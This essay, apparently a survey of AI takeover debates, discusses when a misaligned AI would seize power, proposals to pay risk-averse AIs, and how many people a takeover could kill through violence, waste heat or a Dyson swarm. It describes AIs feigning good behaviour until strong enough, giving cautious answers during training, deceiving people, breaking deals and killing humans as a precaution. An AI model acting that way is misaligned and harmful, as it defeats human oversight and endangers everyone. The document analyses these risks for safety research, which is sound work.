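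An AI might also have more than one kind of preference. Suppose a small share of resources satisfies 99.9 percent of what it cares about, and satisfaction of the remaining 0.1 percent grows in proportion to the resources it holds. If that small share were secure, the AI would try to seize power only if its chance of success exceeded 99.9 percent, because its desire for more would be too weak to justify a greater risk of failure.

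It is hard to say how common satiable preferences would be. Many human aims have diminishing returns, and few people care what happens in other galaxies. But a goal about local things can still be insatiable. An AI that wanted a workshop to run well might want a well-run workshop on every planet, and value the millionth as much as the first.

### When control is the safer option

In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger questions both probabilities. He agrees that risk aversion restrains an AI "as long as seizing power is the risky move", but says that taking charge can be much safer than leaving things to others, as people learn from group projects. Takeover sounds dangerous to us because it endangers us, but for the AI, leaving people in control may be more dangerous. They could, for example, build another AI that is less risk-averse and threatens the existing one.

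In the model, this means that *q* may be lower than it looks. An AI with satiable preferences is safe only to the extent that the arrangement satisfying them is secure. If it has a 95 percent chance of keeping its salary and a 97 percent chance of taking over successfully, it does better to take over, even if it wants nothing beyond the salary.

Bensinger also thinks AIs are very unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake, so a deal that an AI makes while it is weak and uncertain would stop constraining it once it was confident it could win. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly predicts that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with an AI that has a strong goal of self-preservation, but that the deal would probably last only until the AI was able to disempower them. Deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a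 conflict, and this condition may not hold with sufficiently intelligent AIs.

MacAskill answers that this assumes a sudden jump to godlike ability. He expects a series of intermediate systems, each of which could help people align or control the next. He thinks *p* will stay well below *q* for a while, and that work done in that period may keep people from ever facing a misaligned AI that is sure to win. Bensinger expects people and their AIs to make almost no progress on alignment in that time if companies are racing. He compares gradual progress to a ruler giving a general one new soldier a day. While the general is too weak to stage a coup, the ruler can learn little from tests about what he will do when he is strong enough.

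A misaligned AI may wait to seize power until its chances improve. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding today and expects a 90 percent chance in five years, with an even chance that people will replace it before then. Waiting raises its overall chance from 10 percent to 45 percent. During those five years it would behave well, and from the outside it would look just like an AI that never meant to rebel.

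So the two sides can accept the same account of how a rational AI would choose. They disagree about how long *p* would stay below *q* and how much people could achieve in the meantime.

### Paying a risk-averse AI

MacAskill and the philosopher Elliott Thornley develop the salary idea into a proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They want companies to train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last, whatever the AIs' final goals turn out to be. Other safety measures would stay in place. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes deals as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to give an AI the right motives and monitoring also falls short.

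Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An AI with CARA values wealth *w* at 1 − e^(−α*w*), where α sets how risk-averse it is. Wealth here includes the present value of all the AI's future pay. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $394 is worth about 0.98 and no amount of money is worth more than 1, so a few hundred dollars would give the AI nearly as much value as owning the universe.

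Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over and there is a 51 percent chance that people will honour their offer. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that about $394 would then be enough to make it cooperate, which is a wage of roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay at 10 percent a year. An AI with the same beliefs that values resources linearly would need to be offered about 98 percent of the universe.

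More generally, the offer has to exceed −ln(1 − *p*/*q*)/α. If the AI's trust in the offer rises from 51 to 90 percent, the minimum offer falls from $394 to about $81. If trust falls to 50.1 percent, the minimum rises only to about $622. If trust is 50 percent or lower, no offer is large enough, because even the whole universe is worth no more than 1 to the AI. So being reliable matters far more than being generous. This AI would choose a human employer who offered $394 and whom it thought 51 percent likely to deliver over a rival that offered the universe and that it thought 50 percent likely to deliver.

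Developers wouldn't have to give an AI a precise level of risk aversion. An AI with an α of one millionth would be almost risk-neutral about a gamble for $2,000, but paying it about $3.94 million would still keep it from rebelling in the same situation. That is around $1,000 a day, which a company could afford if the AI did superhuman work. Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an AI with an α of 1 would rather try to steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of $394.

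Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers earn an AI's trust by paying it during training and deployment, making public commitments, and setting aside channels in which nobody ever makes a false offer. These channels would help the AI recognize real offers, since developers control almost everything it sees and many apparent offers would be tests. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that MacAskill also wants institutions through which humans and AIs can make credible contracts.

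In return for payment, AIs could do safety research or reveal that they are misaligned, which would give researchers a real case to study. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, a reader objected that payments would remove warning shots, because only an AI that was sure to win would still rebel, and by then nobody could do anything about it. The reply was that an AI that gave compelling evidence of its misalignment in return for payment would serve much the same purpose as a failed rebellion, without the damage.

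### Where risk aversion can backfire

Whether a risk-averse AI would try to seize power depends largely on what it is risk-averse about. It might have steeply diminishing returns on what it spends in any one year but value each extra year of existence as much as the last. If it expected people to replace it within ten years, it would then prefer a coin flip between immediate deletion and a thousand years in charge. The CARA proposal avoids this by applying diminishing returns to the whole stream of future pay.

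A humanlike goal could be more dangerous than paperclips in this respect. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that cares only about human welfare and is risk-averse about it. Its CARA utility curve flattens as welfare rises but falls without limit as welfare drops. In units where α is 1, if a good future has a welfare of 20, a hellish one −20, and extinction zero, then the good future has a utility of almost 1 and the hellish one about −485 million. Even a one-in-100-million chance of the hellish future would outweigh a near certainty of the good one, so this AI would prefer that humanity go extinct.

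Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI combining constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with a goal of maximising welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to protect it from a worse fate. They advise companies not to combine the two unless respect for rules, laws and instructions also constrains the AI. The case matters for partial misalignment because this AI cares about the right thing but is lethal because of its attitude to risk.

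### Whether training can produce it

Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion is easier to instil than good values. Trainers can compute which of two gambles a risk-averse agent should choose, but they often can't tell whether an AI has followed their instructions in a million lines of code. Risk aversion is also compatible with many final goals, so developers have much more room for error than if they had to instil the complete set of human values. If they aim for helpfulness and the AI ends up wanting paperclips, risk aversion can still work as a failsafe, so long as the AI wants paperclips in a way that makes it cautious about resources.

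In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested one method on four language models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula with α at 0.01. They then trained each model to respond as it would if such a description were in its instructions. The training prompts described open-ended decisions and left out the numerical menus the researchers later used to test the models.

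In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two bets. The first offers an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000. If the bet it chooses fails, it loses the $70,000. An agent that maximised expected money would choose the second bet. The CARA agent chooses the first because it is less likely to lose the $70,000.

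Both Gemma models learned to choose about as cautiously as they did when given the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The order reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the question format. The best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained directly on the benchmark. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

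These results are encouraging, but they come from questions about imaginary money. A real opportunity to take over would differ from the training questions in much more than the size of the prize, and nobody can safely stage one. Thornley and MacAskill propose training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, and they admit that a huge gap remains between those prizes and a real takeover. They also admit that an AI that was already ambitious and knew it was in training could give cautious answers until its developers deployed it. They think risk-aversion training would make such an AI less likely to arise, but developers couldn't rely on it to change one that already existed.

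### Bargaining with an AI that wants everything

If training fails to make an AI risk-averse, people might still bargain with it, though they would have to give it far more. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that wants to take over the world and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The AI offers not to try if the developers agree not to delete it, and suggests that they give it 20 percent of the future and keep the rest. The developers might then reveal defences the AI hadn't known about, which would cut its odds to 5 percent and reduce its share accordingly.

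If an AI's values are linear in resources, a guaranteed 20 percent of all resources is worth as much to it as a 20 percent chance of getting everything. It gains from the deal only if a fight would destroy something it wants, or if the developers offer slightly more than 20 percent. People benefit greatly, because they give up a fifth of a very large future to remove a one-in-five chance of losing all of it. The deal depends on both sides agreeing on the odds and trusting each other to keep the terms. It also leaves a misaligned AI with a fifth of all resources, and the AI's chance of successfully seizing power might not stay at 20 percent.

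*Agenda* also considers a much stronger AI, with a 99.9 percent chance of success, that asks for 99.9 percent of the reachable universe and offers to leave people the rest. Even 0.1 percent would be enormous for humanity, but once people had handed over everything else, they could not make the AI keep the deal.

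## Deaths caused by the takeover itself

Many people could die while an AI tries to seize power, before it puts the planet's resources to its own use. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that the takeover could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. The death toll depends largely on how strong the AI is when it acts and whether it still needs people.

### Why killing might help an AI win

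A government dealing with a catastrophe can spare less attention and fewer people for shutting down a rogue AI. An AI that expected organised resistance might therefore improve its chances of taking over by causing mass deaths.

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that a weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and might kill some of them by carrying out its threats. People would soon ignore an AI that never acted on its threats, so it could have a reason to kill even when a particular death gained it nothing directly.

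Humans might still be in danger after a takeover. If the AI had most of the power but not all of it, the remaining humans would still pose some threat to it. Greenblatt thinks killing most of them could then raise the AI's odds of staying in charge, perhaps slightly or by a lot.

### Weaker AIs may kill more people

Christiano and Greenblatt both think that a more capable AI may kill fewer people while seizing power. A vastly superhuman AI might be able to take control of the important computers, weapons and institutions with very little violence. An AI that was only just strong enough to win would have fewer options, and might be unable to make sure of victory without killing people.

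Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. An AI in that position would gain almost nothing by killing people to win a conflict, though this might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win.

Soares expects less of this kind of fighting. He replies to Christiano that a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage, which would keep any conflict short. MacAskill hopes gradual progress would give people time to work on alignment, but it would also lengthen the period in which AIs were strong enough to do great harm and too weak to win decisively.

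Some takeover attempts during that period would fail, and a failed attempt could still kill a great many people. Greenblatt points out that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one would benefit from mass deaths. If each of ten AIs independently had a 5 percent chance of benefiting, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one did. AIs that rebelled at poor odds because they expected to be deleted would fail especially often.

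A commenter on Soares's post argues that in many futures where an all-powerful AI eventually appears, a weaker AI will already have tried and failed to eradicate humanity. Such a failure might lead governments to act in time, or it might leave them less able to act. Greenblatt adds that measures that can't prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce the number of people killed in the process.

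Conflict among the AIs could also kill people, particularly if they were racing each other for resources. Their rivalry would not necessarily protect humans. Another commenter compares them to the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still subjugated the people whose land they wanted.

### Why an AI might need people for a while

Today's AI systems run in data centres that people build, power and repair. If enough of them died, the systems would stop running. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, makes this point in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study concludes that a severe enough pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure AI currently depends on.

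An AI might need political support as well as labour. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a transitional period. Those allies might be officials who thought they were using the AI, or a faction that expected a share of the power. Indiscriminate killing would endanger them and give them a reason to change sides.

This protection would weaken as robots took over the work, and a patient AI could wait for that before trying to take over. It also wouldn't cover everyone, since an AI that needed engineers to keep the power on would have no similar reason to spare soldiers trying to cut the power.

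A weak AI would have the most to gain from killing people, but it would also need them most, so selective violence would often make more sense than trying to kill everyone. That could still cause an unprecedented number of deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive, and the same share of today's population would be about 250 million.

### The fear of a rival superintelligence

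In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might be unable to challenge the first AI, but a second superintelligence could. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than making all of its infrastructure robust against whatever people built next.

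The AI could instead watch people closely and stop any such project. Soares writes in a footnote that this would be much harder than killing them, because some clever people would try to subvert the monitoring.

One commenter in the discussion argues that a secure AI would need very few resources to guard people. He or she imagines several superintelligent police for every human, using the same robots and software that the AI's society already used everywhere else. The police wouldn't use much energy compared with human bodies.

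Whether this reply works depends on how much energy the AI has. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If the guards for each person used ten times that, guarding eight billion people would take roughly 8 trillion watts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output, so an AI that had begun to harvest the Sun could easily spare it. But it is also around two-fifths of all the energy people use today, so an AI that had only just taken over the world's existing power stations couldn't easily spare it. It would need guards that used less energy, or fewer people to guard.

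Another commenter doubts that a strong superintelligence would have much to fear from human inventors, because it would be far better than people at building the next generation of AI. Its main worry should instead be whether its successors would share its goals. Somebody answered that an AI can have more than one problem at a time. The commenter replied that a human-built rival would matter only if AI progress slowed soon after passing the human level, so that the first superintelligence couldn't get far ahead. On this view, Soares's argument applies to the transition but not to a world that an AI already dominates.

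Destroying human technology might also be enough to remove the threat of a rival superintelligence, because people couldn't build one for a very long time without chip factories or data centres. The commenter who proposed this recognised that most people might die anyway, since they depend on a global supply chain. But the AI wouldn't need to hunt down the survivors.

The rival argument is therefore most convincing for the short period after the AI has won and before it is secure. Soares offers it only as an extra reason, and thinks an indifferent AI's use of resources would be enough to kill everyone.

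### From mass death to extinction

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would end the species only if it killed virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people live in and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it in time.

An AI that kills to gain power has less reason to keep killing as humanity nears extinction. The people most able to stop it are those who command armies, run networks or could build another AI. A few thousand survivors on remote islands would be no danger to it for generations, and finding them would take effort. If the AI killed them too, it would probably be because it was extremely cautious or wanted something else, such as the islands.

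RAND's study examined whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by analyzing nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, counting an attempt as successful only if every human died.

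The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. It couldn't rule out pathogens, but couldn't tell whether they were a likely cause of extinction. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The Sociable reports that the team judged geoengineering "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

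The study also identified four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they would help it and not detect it
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI lacking any of these would fail. He thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that had all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

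The study concluded that extinction by these three means wasn't plausible unless an actor intended it, and that even then the actor would have to overcome major constraints. This counts against the idea that extinction would follow easily from a war or plague that an AI had started for some other purpose. It doesn't refute Soares, because an AI could intend to kill everyone purely as a precaution. According to the study, a collapse could still lead to extinction indirectly, because survivors would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster. The study also notes that an actor might combine several methods.

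Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that killing everyone would be far easier once people had permanently lost control, because the AI could then take billions of years to do it. This is a strong reply to the claim that isolated communities would escape, since isolation protects people much better from a disease than from an AI that rules permanently. However, the argument doesn't explain why the AI would want to kill everyone.

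Vermeer has since become more dismissive of the forecasts. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (September 2026) quoted him as calling predictions of extinction "prophecies", on the grounds that they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would lead to it. But a confident prediction that some people would survive a takeover also has to rest on untestable assumptions. The column concludes from the study that people should worry about the humans who run AI systems and not about the systems. That goes further than the study, which examined what an AI would need to succeed and found one threat that couldn't be ruled out and another that it considered real.

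### How much care would prevent these deaths

Greenblatt thinks an AI's motivation to keep humans alive probably wouldn't prevent many deaths in the takeover itself if it were extremely small, but might if it were large.

Suppose an AI values victory at 1 and counts the death of everyone as a loss of *c*, with smaller death tolls in proportion. It can try to take over without killing anyone, or it can use a violent plan that kills half of humanity but is more likely to work. It will choose violence if that raises its chance of success by more than *c*/2.

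| Chance that the gentle plan fails | Chance that the violent plan fails | Value of *c* above which the AI chooses the gentle plan |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 20 percent | 0.4 |
| 2 percent | 1 percent | 0.02 |
| 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 2 in a billion |

An AI with a *c* of one in a million would kill half of humanity in the first two cases and nobody in the third. Its values are the same in all three, but only in the third is it strong enough that sparing people barely lowers its odds of success. This is Christiano and Greenblatt's point about weak AIs again, and it explains why slight care is so unreliable during a takeover. Even an AI with a *c* of one in a thousand would hold back only if violence improved its odds by less than 0.05 percentage points.

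An AI that cared strongly about the people now alive might avoid causing these deaths. But a partly misaligned AI might instead have learned to value the survival of the species. It could then accept the deaths of 99 percent of humanity during its takeover, since the remaining 80 million people would be more than enough for the species to survive.

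## How an indifferent AI would kill people by using resources

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the survivors of a takeover would die because the AI would use up the things that keep them alive. In his view, this would happen even if they were no threat to the AI and it never set out to kill them.

Soares limits the argument to an AI that is "truly indifferent" to humanity and to sentient life. Some commenters objected that a real AI might care about people a little, or might have something to gain from them. Soares replied that his post wasn't about those cases. He agreed that the post alone isn't enough to show that everyone will probably die, because that conclusion also requires an argument that the AI won't care about people at all.

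### Soares's argument

Soares starts with an AI that has goals unrelated to human ones and can achieve them better with more resources. Living things contain energy that the AI could use to think faster, design better technology or launch space probes sooner. Probes that leave earlier can get to more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant ones out of reach.

Soares gives two reasons why the AI could kill people even though Earth has very little energy compared with the rest of the universe and the AI could mine asteroids instead. First, if it took the Sun's energy, people would die even if its machines never touched them. Second, it could take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, which is all the life on Earth, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

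Suppose the AI spends one unit of energy to harvest a forest and gets five from burning it. It gains four units, however much energy it already gets from the Sun. Four units may be a tiny part of its total, but an indifferent AI puts no value on the forest or the people who depend on it, so even a tiny gain is enough reason to burn the forest.

One commenter thinks this leaves out what they call "legwork". An AI has only so many machines at a time, and those burning plants in Antarctica can't also build solar collectors in space. If the machines in the example could gain 20 units elsewhere, the AI would leave the forest alone for now. Another commenter answers that a capable AI would build more machines.

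The objection holds while machines are scarce, but that period might be short if machines can build copies of themselves. It also applies only to things the AI has to go out and collect, whereas industry can change the climate even in places no machine visits.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. When machines release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses a simple equation for this balance to examine how long a planet could support both life and a growing industry.

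The world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much, so power use would match the absorbed sunlight after 12 to 13 doublings.

Earth would then have to radiate twice as much energy as it does now. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. Earth's effective temperature, meaning the temperature of a perfectly black object that radiates as much as Earth does, would rise from about 255 to about 303 kelvin. The surface is warmer than this because the atmosphere traps heat. If the atmosphere kept trapping heat in the same proportion, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 69°C.

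Human life would be in danger well before that. The table shows the results of applying Balbi and Lingam's equation to today's power use, alongside the danger thresholds they collect from other research.

| Doublings of today's power use | Warming from waste heat alone | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4°C | Small |
| 9 | 6°C | Possible collapse of global biodiversity |
| 10 | 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
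| 12 | 40°C | Close to the point at which Earth could start losing its water |

Balbi and Lingam think their equation probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out other changes to the climate that would come with industrial growth. Ten doublings would take 350 years at 2 percent growth a year, which is about the average rate since 1800, but only ten years if an AI's industry doubled in size every year.

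Yudkowsky and Soares use this route in their book's fictional takeover. According to I'd Rather Be Writing's *book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*, fusion plants multiply in the story until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans, used as coolant, boil away. If Balbi and Lingam's equation still held at such temperatures, the average surface temperature would reach 100°C after waste heat matched sunlight but before it reached twice that level.

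The amount of warming depends on where the power comes from. Fusion and fission release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, the only added heat would come from sunlight that Earth now reflects. The equation gives a warming of about 27°C for that case, and people would also have nowhere to grow food.

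### Sunlight

An AI that kept growing would eventually have a reason to move its industry into space, because it is hard to get rid of heat on Earth and far more energy is available elsewhere. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth receives one part in two billion of that.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might collect most of its star's light. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* explains his reasoning that a civilisation growing by 1 percent a year would grow about a trillionfold in 3,000 years, far more than the sunlight reaching one planet could support. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting the star. An AI could build one gradually, using energy from the first collectors to make more.

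A swarm of solar collectors between Earth and the Sun would block some of Earth's sunlight. If the collectors were evenly spread and covered 10 percent of the sky around the Sun, they would block 10 percent of Earth's sunlight. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, if nothing made up for the loss, Earth would cool by about 7°C at 10 percent coverage and about 46°C at 50 percent.

Most of the dimming would come late. If the number of collectors doubled at a steady rate, Earth would still have 99 percent of its sunlight seven doublings before the swarm was complete, and the final doubling would block half of the original sunlight.

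Soares says the biosphere would freeze, but that depends on what the AI did with the energy it captured, because collectors and computers get hot and give off infrared radiation. If the swarm gave off all the captured energy as infrared, Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now. If the AI stored the energy or used it to launch probes, Earth would receive much less and would freeze. Crops would fail even if the ground stayed warm, because plants can't live on that infrared.

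A Dyson swarm outside Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach Earth but would also send heat back towards it. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated that a complete swarm would warm the planet by 140°C (reported in Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*). He looked for a design that would keep Earth habitable, and found that a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. An indifferent AI might happen to build something similar, but it wouldn't choose the design to keep Earth habitable.

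Mercury contains enough material to enclose the Sun in thin mirrors, though one of Soares's readers doubts that the solar system has enough to enclose it. Spread evenly over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the planet's material would form a layer more than a millimetre thick, which may not be enough for heavy machinery.

The swarm's construction time is harder to estimate. Another reader would be mildly surprised if an AI dimmed the Sun by more than 20 percent within two decades, but finds it plausible within a century. If it took closer to a century, the swarm might mostly kill people who hadn't been born when the AI took over.

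### Living matter

Soares says that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't checked it for years.

Burning everything alive would release roughly 1.65 × 10²² joules, based on published figures. *The Woody Planet* puts the carbon in all living things at about 550 billion tonnes. Dry biomass weighs about twice as much as its carbon, according to the conversion in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, so total dry biomass is about 1.1 trillion tonnes. *Practical and thermodynamic constraints on electromicrobially accelerated CO2 mineralization* equates 20 billion tonnes of dry biomass with 300 × 10¹⁸ joules, or 15 billion joules a tonne.

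How this compares with a day's sunlight varies by location, because forests hold close to 80 percent of all biomass on roughly 40 million square kilometres. Earth absorbs an average of about 21 million joules of sunlight per square metre per day.

| Where the square metre is | Energy in living matter | Equivalent in average sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on Earth, on average | 32 million joules | 1.6 days |
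| On land, on average | 110 million joules | 5 days |
| In a forest, on average | 330 million joules | 16 days |

Soares's figure is therefore about right for a thin forest and about six times too high for the planet as a whole. The difference doesn't affect his argument much, since he only needs the energy to be worth collecting. It would probably be worth collecting from a dense forest but not from a desert.

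The biosphere holds about as much energy as the world now uses in 25 years. That could be very useful to an AI that had just taken over the existing power stations. But an AI with a complete Dyson swarm would gain very little from it, because the Sun gives out the same amount in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Human bodies contain very little of this energy. *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?* puts the carbon in all living people at 0.06 billion tonnes. At the same energy per tonne, burning everyone would power the world for about a day. People would be much more likely to die because an AI had taken their forests and fields than because it had used the atoms in their bodies, though Yudkowsky is right that it could use those atoms.

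A reader of Soares's post pointed out that living matter is stored sunlight, so an AI could burn it only once. The reply was that the AI could burn it for a quick boost of energy and then put solar panels on the cleared land. Burning the whole biosphere would release 550 billion tonnes of carbon into an atmosphere that now holds 750 billion.

### Why industrial growth may matter most

Christiano agrees with Soares that an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people in the process. But he thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrialisation is "much more important than the dyson sphere" and easier to believe.

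The order of events supports him, because waste heat could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable after about ten doublings of today's power use, well before the 44 or so needed to match the Sun's entire output. The AI could do this damage without any industry in space. Factories also pollute, use fresh water and take up land, so they could do great harm before waste heat became a serious problem.

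*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which machines take over the resources people need to live, without anyone intending to kill people. Robots take over almost all work, gain legal rights, and eventually become the main consumers as well as the main producers. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. Pollution that poisons people but doesn't harm machines builds up. Some people protest violently and the machines kill them, and most of the rest starve.

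This scenario involves no sudden seizure of power, but food and land would run out the same way if there were one. It also stops slightly short of extinction, because Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the death of all or almost all humans. A few people might go on farming land that the machines didn't use. Large changes in temperature or sunlight would be much harder to survive, because they would reach even the isolated communities that could escape a plague.

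Christiano thinks an AI is more likely to grow this fast because it is competing with other AIs than because it is merely indifferent to people. A few days' lead could win one of the competing AIs a much larger share of everything, while a society of AIs as a whole would gain almost nothing in the long run from finishing a few days earlier. He considers this kind of conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. It could kill people even if the AIs had some concern for them, because any AI that slowed down to protect them might lose to one that didn't.

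### Horses, cows and ants

A capable enough AI could replace people with machines that did more for it. Soares often hears the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Cows are still common because we can't yet turn their raw materials into anything we find more useful, and he thinks their numbers might also collapse if laboratories learned to grow meat.

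The comparison with horses shows that being useful protects an animal only until something better replaces it. But horses depended on their owners for food and breeding, so their numbers could fall because owners stopped raising them. People feed themselves and have children without help from an AI. Losing their jobs to machines wouldn't drive humans extinct unless the machines also took their land, damaged the climate or blocked the Sun.

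Horses also didn't die out. Soares says some remain because some people like them, and he accepts that humans would be safe with an AI that liked having people around. His example therefore supports a prediction of extinction only if the AI has no such feelings, which he assumed from the start.

A commenter offers ants as a better comparison. People don't trade with ants and find many of them annoying, but exterminating them all isn't worth the effort. This is a fair reason to doubt that an indifferent AI would hunt people down, but it is less relevant to side effects. Ants have survived human industry because most of the planet has stayed at temperatures they can stand, whereas an AI that went through ten more doublings on Earth would make it too hot for people.

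### What has to be true of the AI

An indifferent AI would kill people in this way only if more resources always helped it achieve its goals. An AI with goals it could fully satisfy would stop growing once it had enough resources. If it needed only 32 times today's power use, its waste heat would warm Earth by less than half a degree, although its factories might do other damage.

Heat from the AI's industry would become dangerous only if the AI also did much of its early growing on Earth. It would have to start here, because the machines are here, but it could move heavy industry to the Moon or Mercury before the heat reached that point. One commenter expects an AI to rely on human infrastructure at first and later to use mainly resources that people can't reach. In that case the greatest danger would come from the swarm, and people might have decades or longer before it darkened the sky.

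The last requirement is that the AI give no weight to human survival, because even slight care could outweigh a small gain in resources.

A patient AI would be less dangerous, but not necessarily safe. It would have little reason to burn forests for a quick boost, and it could wait for cleaner technology or for factories in space. Christiano mentions the opposite case, an AI that values present resources far more than future ones and so wouldn't accept any delay.

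However, waste heat depends on how much power the AI uses on Earth, not on how quickly that use grew. Balbi and Lingam find that growth of only 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than a thousand years. At that rate, the ten doublings that would make large areas of Earth too hot for people would take about 700 years. Everyone alive at the takeover could die of old age first, and even if the heat eventually killed all humans, it would be too late to count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition, which has a 300-year limit.

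## What it would cost an AI to keep humans alive

An AI that put even a slight value on human survival might avoid wrecking Earth if sparing it took few enough resources. Some people expect it to take so few that the AI's values hardly matter. Yudkowsky argues against this idea in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He attributes it to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible and argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so large.

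Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. If it left a hole so that sunlight could still reach Earth, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky argues that the AI may not give up even this small share, just as the French billionaire Bernard Arnault doesn't give $77, about the same share of his $170 billion fortune, to everyone who points out that he can afford it.

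### Earth's share of the sunlight

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. At Earth's distance *d*, it covers a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius, so its share of the sunlight is (*R*/2*d*)². For a radius of 6,400 kilometres and a distance of 150 million kilometres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

A real swarm would have to give up more than this, because the Sun is a disc in our sky, not a point. In a shell of collectors halfway between the Sun and Earth, a hole 3,200 kilometres in radius would be enough if the Sun were a point. But people looking through that hole would see less than a ten-thousandth of the real Sun's face. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth's whole day side, the hole's radius would have to be the average of Earth's radius and the Sun's, or about 351,000 kilometres. That hole would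 take up about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the shell, which is 12,000 times Yudkowsky's figure.

The hole would also have to follow Earth. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a fixed gap between them would soon drift out of line. Each collector could turn edge-on to the Sun whenever it passed between Earth and the Sun. A simpler rule would be to turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, but this would leave a clear band all the way around the Sun.

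The table gives each loss as the extra time the AI would need to collect ten years' worth of the Sun's full output.

| What the AI lets through | Share of sunlight lost | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
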